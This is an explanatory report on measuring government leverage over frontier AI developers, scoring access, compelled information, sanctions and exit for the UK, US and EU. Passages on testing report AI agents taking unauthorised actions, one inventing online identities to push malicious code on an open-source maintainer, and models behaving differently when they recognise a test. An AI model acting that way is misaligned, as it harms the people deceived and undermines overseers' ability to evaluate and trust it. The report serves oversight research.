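# Measuring state leverage over AI developers: access, information, sanctions and exit

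## What is state leverage over an AI developer?

State leverage over an AI developer is a government's ability to get a company that builds AI models to do what it would not otherwise do, such as hand over a model for testing, explain a safety failure or delay a release. This matters more now because a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, estimated that the United States has five to ten of these companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments worry that misuse of these systems, or a system acting outside human control, could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. To find out whether a new model poses such a risk, officials need access or information that only the company can provide, and the company can agree, refuse, delay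 or provide only part of it.

In May 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that British officials could test their latest models before release. The agreed phrase, "early or priority access", did not specify what officials would get, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its developer's most valuable property. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. The two sides then agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests run on their servers, and that the testers would keep classified information out of their questions, asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Dropping the request did little harm at the time, since officials had found that a chat interface was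 enough for the tests they planned, but it left them unable to study a model's internals.

In 2026, government access to Anthropic's models varied by country and by month. British testers examined Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, that spring, while Germany's cybersecurity agency talked to the company but had no direct access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, but neither Anthropic nor the European Commission would say which configuration it had, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That same month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test beforehand. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first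 time British testers had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

The definition depends heavily on the words "would not otherwise do". If a developer welcomes government testers because they find flaws at public expense, a long record of smooth cooperation is weak evidence of leverage. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the state and the developer want different things.

### Four dimensions

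Leverage has four parts, and a government can be strong in one and weak in the next.

- Access is the state's ability to run tests on a model, or to inspect its internals, itself or through experts it appoints. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for instance, gives the Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts for the work, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* sets out.
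- Compelled information means documents, reports or answers that a developer must give the state by law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the federal government, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.
- A sanction is a cost the state can impose on a developer that refuses a request or breaks a rule. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.
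- Exit is a developer's withdrawal from a testing agreement, a market or a jurisdiction, and hold is how hard a state can make it; a high score for hold means that the developer cannot easily leave. Britain had almost no hold over Anthropic when the company released Mythos 5.1 untested, because British testers had no legal power to demand the model.

A single overall score for leverage would hide the most important gaps. In early 2026 Britain had access that most governments lacked, but a company could end it overnight. Depending on a company's consent can also affect how testers behave while they have access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME, adding that this is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. The institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. It cites security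 and intellectual property, but outsiders cannot tell whether wanting to stay on good terms with companies is also a reason.

Conversely, heavy fines are of little use to a regulator that cannot learn when to impose them. The EU's AI Act was already law in spring 2026, yet the Commission would not say whether its own supervisors had seen Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised they would get access "if needed" once their enforcement powers began in August. The power to punish may also lose a government some of the access that companies give freely to bodies without it. RUSI found that developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's supervisors because those supervisors are regulators.

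Access and compelled information both let the state learn about a developer, but they fail in different ways. A company's report contains only what the company knows and has chosen to write down, while a test can reveal something the company missed. In August 2026 British testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents (models that carry out strings of actions by themselves) taking unauthorised actions in the lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But testing a finished model tells officials little about how the company trained it or what its staff did with it before anyone outside knew it existed, so for that they need documents and answers from the company.

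### The governments' institutions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. It started with £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It tests models by agreement with their developers and relies on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in November. The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its evaluations are also voluntary. Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names, and RUSI reads the change as part of a wider turn towards national security.

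The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents as well as evaluate models, so it is a regulator in a sense that AISI and CAISI are not. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue companies. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has a supervisory role, and the attorney general can also sue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

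### Where things stood at the start of 2024

At the start of 2024, governments had many promises from developers but very little law. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had voluntarily committed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments. The White House summarised these commitments in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and published the pledge document under the same title (2023). The pledge did not promise governments access to any model, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, set no penalty for a breach, and was to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House called the pledges "an important bridge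 to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ten national governments, the EU and ten companies endorsed a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which they only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The UK government's summary of the summit went further, stating that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. No participant took on a legal duty to submit a model. The main binding obligation on frontier developers was the reporting duty in Biden's order, which rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950. EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act in December, but the Act was not yet in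 force.

### Why the threat to leave matters

In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people deal with an organisation that displeases them. They can exit, by taking their business elsewhere, or use voice, by staying and complaining. Exit disciplines the organisation through the loss it causes, and the prospect of that loss gives complaints their weight. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, extended the argument to governments and traced it back to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange because merchants could use it to move their wealth out of a ruler's reach, so rulers had to govern with more restraint. Hirschman was less positive about the modern version, in which owners of capital also threaten to leave when a government proposes a tax or reform that the public needs, and the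 threat can be enough to stop it.

However, a credible threat to leave does not always work. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) explains why with a short game between a government and a citizen, and a developer can take the citizen's place. Suppose the government imposes a demand that lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and raises its own by 1. The developer can leave, for a payoff of E; comply, for a payoff of 0; or object, which lowers its payoff by c, and see whether the government backs down. If the government ignores the objection, the developer then decides whether to leave or comply. Keeping the developer is worth L to the government, on top of anything it gains from the demand.

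We can solve this by working backwards. If E is zero or less, the developer will stay even if its objection fails, so the government ignores the objection and keeps both the 1 and L. If E is above zero, the developer will leave if its objection fails, so the government gets L if it backs down and 1 if it stands firm. It backs down only if L is greater than 1.

If E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 2, the developer objects, the government gives way, and the developer ends up with 0.8. If L is instead 0.5, the government would stand firm, so the developer, foreseeing this, leaves at once and takes its 0.3. If E falls to −0.5, the developer complies, however much the government values its presence. A company's bargaining power therefore depends on whether it has a tolerable alternative and on how much the government values its presence. Hirschman originally stressed only the first because he implicitly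 assumed that firms always depend on their customers.

The 2023 dispute over weights fits the model well. The companies could leave a voluntary deal without legal penalty, and British officials valued friendly relations more than the weights, so the government gave way. Ministers also had to consider Britain's AI economy, which was worth £5.8 billion in 2023, and the leading companies could expand or withdraw part of it, as TIME noted. No company left, as the model predicts, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. The absence of departures is therefore poor evidence that a government has strong leverage.

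The game simplifies by having one round and assuming that each side knows what the other wants. A real developer can also leave in small steps. It loses very little by withholding one model from testers while keeping its office, customers and other agreements.

### Home states and market states

E depends heavily on where the developer is. A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters, staff and chips, while a market state is one where it only sells. The US is the home state of most frontier developers that Western governments want to oversee. Hirschman expected the threat of capital flight to be much weaker in the largest and most powerful countries, because capitalists there feel that they have nowhere else to go and so turn to voice, trying to shape public opinion and policy. By that reasoning, an American developer would fight a federal bill but might respond to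 a similar bill in a smaller country by keeping its products out.

If the US and Britain both required developers to submit every new model for testing, with the same fine for refusal, a US company could comply with the British law, pay the fine or stop selling in Britain. It would have a reason to stop selling there if the fine exceeded the profit it expected from British customers. To escape the US law, it would have to move its researchers and data centres abroad. Opinions differ on whether that is possible. A commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, saw no country both rich and independent enough to receive such a company, while Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argued that other democracies could offer developers better conditions as a hedge.

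In 2026 the US showed how much further a home state's power can extend. On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees. RUSI reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. No market state could have given that order. The EU could not even be sure that its law applied to Mythos while Anthropic kept the model off the European market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether attacks on European systems would bring such a model under the AI Act.

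A home state can also decide what other governments see. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". The administration had dropped its objection by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report. British law did not change during this period. The Bletchley statement had already put home states first by giving governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries" and a vaguer responsibility to countries where companies deploy them.

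Some places fit neither description neatly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some of a home state's leverage, but its parent company is American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, but a company can move its headquarters to Texas and keep its American investors, chips and customers. California's leverage therefore depends largely on the researchers who want to live there and the size of its market.

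## How can leverage be scored?

Scoring each government from 0 to 4 on each dimension makes it easier to compare them. A score of 0 means a state has no leverage on that dimension, and 4 means it has about as much as a government could have. The scores are editorial judgements based on the public record, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably score a government one point higher or lower.

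| Level | Access | Compelled information | Sanctions | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only what the developer publishes | None | Leaving costs little |
| 1 | By favour, one model at a time | Voluntary disclosure | Damage to reputation | Leaving costs some sales |
| 2 | A standing agreement that the developer can end | Fixed reports required by law | Fines that are small against revenue | Leaving costs a major market |
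| 3 | A legal right that the state has not used, or can use only after release | The state may put its own questions, with a penalty for refusing | Fines scaled to turnover | Leaving costs chips, staff or finance |
| 4 | A legal right that the state has used before release and that reaches model internals | The state can also verify the answers and see how the developer uses models internally | Power to restrict or withdraw a model | The state can block departure |

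The access scale ranks arrangements by how hard it is for the developer to refuse, not by how much the testers learn. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. Because the companies could have refused, a government with the same access on the same terms would score only 1.

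A legal right that the state has never used scores at most level 3, even if it applies before release, because its reach is uncertain. A statute may grant "access to the model" without specifying whether that means a chat window or the model's internals, and officials and company lawyers may not settle the question until the state uses the right. A state that has tested before release, but only through a chat window, also stays at level 3.

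For compelled information, the biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a developer files fixed reports, so it knows in advance what it will have to disclose. At level 3, officials can ask their own questions, which lets them follow up a rumour or an incident that lawmakers didn't foresee. They still depend on the company's honesty, because they can't check the answers until level 4.

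Power over a model ranks above fines because a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while an order to withdraw a model takes away the income from it. A government can have this power without an AI law that sets fines, as the June 12 directive showed. The sanctions score is therefore the highest level the state reaches, even if it lacks the levels below.

Hold is scored on the easiest exit that would free the developer from the demand. That exit could be as small as no longer sending models to testers or as large as moving the whole company abroad.

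### On paper and in use

Each government gets two scores on each dimension. The on-paper score covers what the law or agreement provides, and the in-use score covers what the state has visibly obtained or done. Hold depends partly on facts outside any statute, such as market size, so its on-paper score also covers what a developer stands to lose. The in-use score excludes legal rights that officials have never exercised but includes anything they have visibly obtained by other means.

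There is a good precedent for this in the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental standard-setting body, assesses each country's laws separately from whether they produce results. FATF (2022) writes in its assessment manual that the assessment of results "differs fundamentally" from the assessment of laws. In a review of 120 jurisdictions, FATF (2022) found that 76% had satisfactory laws and regulations overall, but only 10% supervised companies effectively. For identifying who really owns a company, 52% had adequate laws and 9% were substantially effective.

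Economists have found a similar gap in ordinary business regulation. The World Bank's *Doing Business* project recorded how long a procedure, such as getting a construction permit, should take under the rules. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett compared this with the time firms actually needed and found that the official figure did not predict it. The gap was wider where the formal burden was heavier, which they attributed to firms making deals with officials. Frontier developers are few and prominent, so a regulator may find it harder to make quiet exceptions for them than for a local builder. Even so, the AI law that is strictest on paper could leave the most open to negotiation.

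A state can also have more leverage in practice than its legal rights give it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US government a "voluntary" preview of certain models. RUSI argued that a company is in a poor position to refuse when the government has just designated it a supply chain risk. If a developer could not realistically have refused a request, the request counts as a legal right in the in-use score.

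Use is hardest to score for sanctions, because a developer may obey to avoid a fine, and the regulator then seems to have done nothing. A threat therefore counts as use if there is public evidence that it changed what the developer did.

The scores apply at three dates: the end of 2024, just before Trump returned to office; the end of 2025, before the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026; and December 2026, after those powers began. Between these dates, an in-use score can change a lot without any change on paper. For example, the White House briefly objected to British testing in the autumn of 2026, which a score for December alone would miss. The scores therefore make sense only alongside the history.

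### Depth of access and time to test

Testers who can only chat with a model learn much less than testers who can look inside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
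|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query the model and read its outputs and written reasoning; try versions without safety training | Also train it further on the testers' own data and see the probability of each output | Also see and change its internal states, and train it towards any goal the testers choose |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics left out of the training data, details of safeguards | Also a detailed account of the developer's own tests | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
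| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A rare behaviour illustrates the difference between AL1 and AL2. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. Testers who ask the question 1,000 times have a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, of seeing that answer at least once. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, and they know which answer to look for, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

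AL3 matters most when a model can tell that it is in a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research described a joint project with OpenAI on the company's o3 model in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Testers with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning, so they could not have run this experiment.

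Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can still miss that it has recognised a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos Preview, it found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model recognised a test without writing so. The model wrote that it recognised a test in only 0.8% of cases. Apollo Research has an interest in deeper access because it carries out evaluations itself, but these results are a strong reason to reserve the top access score for tests that examine a model's internals.

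Most testers have nothing like this level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no case by January 2026 of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone beyond basic access by agreement, and credits OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Deeper access does not require developers to hand over their weights, which Britain asked for in 2023, because testers can work on a model's internal states through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

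The terms are not yet standard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, adopted the three levels but put a model's raw reasoning in AL2 instead of AL1. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having a system's logs, prompts and records of its actions, but no access to the model's internals. An official who reports "grey-box access" could mean either, so listing what the testers could do is safer. Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of their study, and a regulator may need things that a company's invited evaluators do not, such as the right to return after an incident.

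Most descriptions of access leave out how long testers have with a model. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tools and find only the obvious flaws, because they cannot design new tests or rerun those that failed.

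Under the American order of June 2026, the government asks for access to a model up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The full period is about 21 working days, but a developer could allow much less and still meet the request.

### An invented case

Suppose a country called Arden passes a law on frontier AI. Its technology ministry may test any model sold in Arden, receives a safety report from each developer every year, and may ask the developer further questions. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide revenue, but the ministry cannot take a model off the market. One developer, Corvid, has its staff and chips abroad. Its worldwide revenue is $20 billion a year, including $800 million from Arden, where it makes a yearly profit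 of $200 million.

On paper, Arden scores 3 for access, because its right to test begins only when a model goes on sale. It also scores 3 for compelled information, because the ministry can ask its own questions under penalty but cannot verify the answers. It scores 3 for sanctions, but would score 2 if the law had capped the fine at $10 million, because Corvid takes in that much in under five hours. It scores 1 for hold, because Corvid would lose only 4% of its revenue by leaving.

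Arden looks weaker in practice. The ministry has three testers and has never exercised its legal right. Instead, Corvid lets them query new models for a week before release, under an agreement that Corvid can end at any time. Access therefore scores 2, and the week is too short to meet even AL1. The ministry receives the yearly reports but has never asked a question of its own, so compelled information also scores 2. When a report left out a safety incident, the minister only criticised Corvid in public, so sanctions score 1. After the law passed, Corvid kept its next model out of Arden for six months and its worldwide sales hardly changed, so hold scores 0.

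The case also shows how one dimension can limit another. The largest possible fine is $400 million, and Corvid earns $200 million a year in Arden. Corvid would probably pay the fine once to stay in the market, but if it expected the same fine every year, it would do better to leave. Arden's fines are large because they depend on Corvid's worldwide turnover, but its market is too small for the ministry to impose them repeatedly without driving the company away.

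### Limits of the scores

The scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but no known distance between them, so equal steps can't be treated as equal amounts of power. Suppose Arden moves from 1 to 2 on access while a neighbour moves from 3 to 4, so that each gains one level. If we relabelled the five levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, they would keep the same order, but the neighbour's gain would be seven times Arden's.

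We have no evidence for choosing one set of numbers over another. We can say that one government scores higher than another, or that a government's score has risen, but not that a 4 is twice a 2. A total or average of the four scores would therefore be arbitrary. Some steps are also clearly larger than others. Moving from 0 to 1 on access may take a single favour, while moving from 2 to 3 removes the developer's legal freedom to refuse.

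A more practical objection is that legal power is of little use without skilled staff. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, asked what happens when a government has strict rules but little willingness or capability to enforce them, and the same problem could affect a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. Testing frontier models takes rare expertise. AISI recruited former staff of OpenAI and Google, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four AISI experts using a custom algorithm to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

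Testing a model also takes computing power. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator with the right staff could still miss a danger because it could not afford to run the model for long enough.

The in-use score addresses this objection. A regulator with strong powers and nobody to exercise them scores high on paper and low in use. Britain has the opposite problem, because its skilled testers lack statutory powers. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

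An in-use score can be low for several reasons, and the score alone does not show which one applies. The regulator may lack staff, ministers may not want a fight with the company, or the law may be new. FATF found that countries often rate as ineffective because they have not yet had time to put their policies into practice. Hiring more staff would help an understaffed regulator but would do little about reluctant ministers, and if the law is new, the score may rise without further reform.

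## What testing access do the UK and US have by agreement?

No UK or US federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing, so neither country can formally score above 2 for access. But refusing the US government is much riskier for a company than refusing the UK government.

### How AISI gets its models

AISI works mainly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI had evaluated all of these companies' recent core models, and that Britain was the only country outside the US able to evaluate them before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The government discloses little about these access agreements, so their terms are easiest to judge from how they work in practice.

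The agreements do not appear to guarantee a fixed testing period. At the same hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window", and that it could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. But developers can keep changing a model and its safeguards until the day of release, and testers with only an earlier version cannot tell whether a late fix works.

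AISI has had more success getting deep access. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI described "deep system access" from developers in September 2025, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic reported on their work with the British and American institutes. In late July 2026, AISI ran agents powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against hacking requests. eWeek reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). One Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Customers normally use the models with the filters on, so they should not expect the same rate. AISI ran these tests after both models had come out, which is a good reason for testers to want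 access both before and after release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not promise to publish what it finds. In a written answer of January 2026, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan declined to say whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, citing commercial and security sensitivities. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with companies.

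The public count of AISI's work is also vague. Ministers gave a figure of "over 30 models" in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and repeated it in an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament. AISI certainly tested models between those dates, so the figure is a minimum and can't be used to measure the pace of testing.

The government does not list the models AISI has seen, so outsiders cannot count the ones it has missed. The clearest case of a missed model is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* reported a complaint about the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the complaint concerned the company's transparency and does not establish whether AISI had tested the model before its release.

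### What AISI found in Mythos

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It found that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). A month earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt.

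Anthropic had already said it was withholding the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and some people had dismissed this as publicity. AISI's tests made that explanation much more credible and raised Britain's standing abroad. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

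However, Anthropic had good reason to welcome a test that supported its own account, so the Mythos evaluation is better evidence of AISI's skill than of British leverage.

### CAISI's agreements

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving what was then the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

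On 5 May 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems, so American testers can ask about an actual weapon without revealing to the developer what the government knows about it. This is an advantage over Britain's original 2023 deal, under which testers had to keep classified information out of their questions.

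CAISI still cannot order a developer to fix what it finds. NIST described the purpose of sharing results as "driving voluntary product improvements".

Meta was not among the signatories. In June 2026 the administration pressed it to submit its models. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, described Meta as the last holdout among major American developers. Meta hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), but it is unclear whether it did.

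In December, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX in agreeing to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This agreement does not give CAISI access to Meta's models, since the companies choose the auditors. Meta stayed outside the testing agreements for at least seven weeks after the May announcement without any visible penalty.

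### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second way to get access to unreleased models. Section 3 of the order covers only a model's cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than CAISI's agreements, which cover national security risks in general. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

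Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it after consulting other officials, who share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

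The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. The Federation's proposal allows for this. Federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for money, would assess the standards. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a window of 30 days or less.

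Clause (b) describes what developers can do under a voluntary framework, in three parts.

The first part lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The order does not let officials start this process, so a company can avoid getting an answer by not asking.

The second part lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". This timing is better than tying access to public release, which would have let the select group of companies that first received Anthropic's Mythos use the model before the government had tested it. But the order sets no minimum period and doesn't define "access", so a developer that offered three days with a chat window could say it had taken part. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property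 and how it uses the model.

Under the third part, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, prepare before attackers get similar tools. Choosing partners jointly also gives officials a say in who receives a model, which goes beyond testing it. The Federation pointed out that the order contains no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company that is left out cannot tell why.

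Under the disclaimer in clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The disclaimer accurately describes the order, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a request also has to consider what else the government could do.

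### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed it to selected companies, generally not smaller or open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the government to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies.

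A lawsuit has not made the text public either. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal to AISI. RUSI read the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview. If AISI counts as just another trusted partner, it would have to wait until that preview ended and might have only a few days before release.

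We also do not know how long developers must give testers, whether the tests reach a model's internals, or what happens if officials find a serious danger on day 29. If signatories have promised to hold a release until the government is satisfied, the arrangement is close to a licence, which is how Conner's title describes it. If they have promised only a preview, it differs little from CAISI's agreements.

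Secrecy also weakens the one penalty every voluntary scheme has, which is public criticism. The companies' 2023 commitments were vague, but anyone could read them and accuse a company of breaking them. Nobody outside the framework can do that when its terms are secret.

### The case for voluntary access

Narayan defended the British system to MPs on the grounds that it works. He said that no country outside the US had obtained models before release through a statute, whereas Britain had obtained them by building an institute that developers wanted to work with. He argued that any change should be judged by whether it would improve access.

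This argument is weaker than it sounds. When Narayan gave his evidence, the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so the lack of statutory access elsewhere showed mainly that nobody had tried it. Britain could also keep AISI's agreements and hold a legal power in reserve for any developer that refused access, although Narayan presented the choice as a "switch" from one mechanism to another.

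The important disagreement is over whether developers would cooperate less if that power existed. RUSI's finding of wariness towards the EU's supervisors gives some reason to think they would. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to require its engineers to explain an odd result or suggest where to look next. Developers may also be less willing to remove safeguards for testers whose findings could lead to a fine.

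Agreements are also quicker to change than statutes. As eWeek noted, a testing law would have to specify whether officials may test only a model or also an agent with tools, credentials and internet access. AISI found problems in agents of this kind in its July tests. A law written in 2023, when the main worry was what a chatbot might tell someone, could easily have left such agents out.

In the US, Ball and Frazier argued for voluntary testing partly because they doubted that the president could require anything more. They considered three laws:

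- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence contracts priority, subsidise the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. Biden had relied on it for his reporting duty, but Ball and Frazier thought that compelling a company to disclose a model did not fit any of these powers neatly.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would need a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.
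- The Communications Act of 1934 had the same problem.

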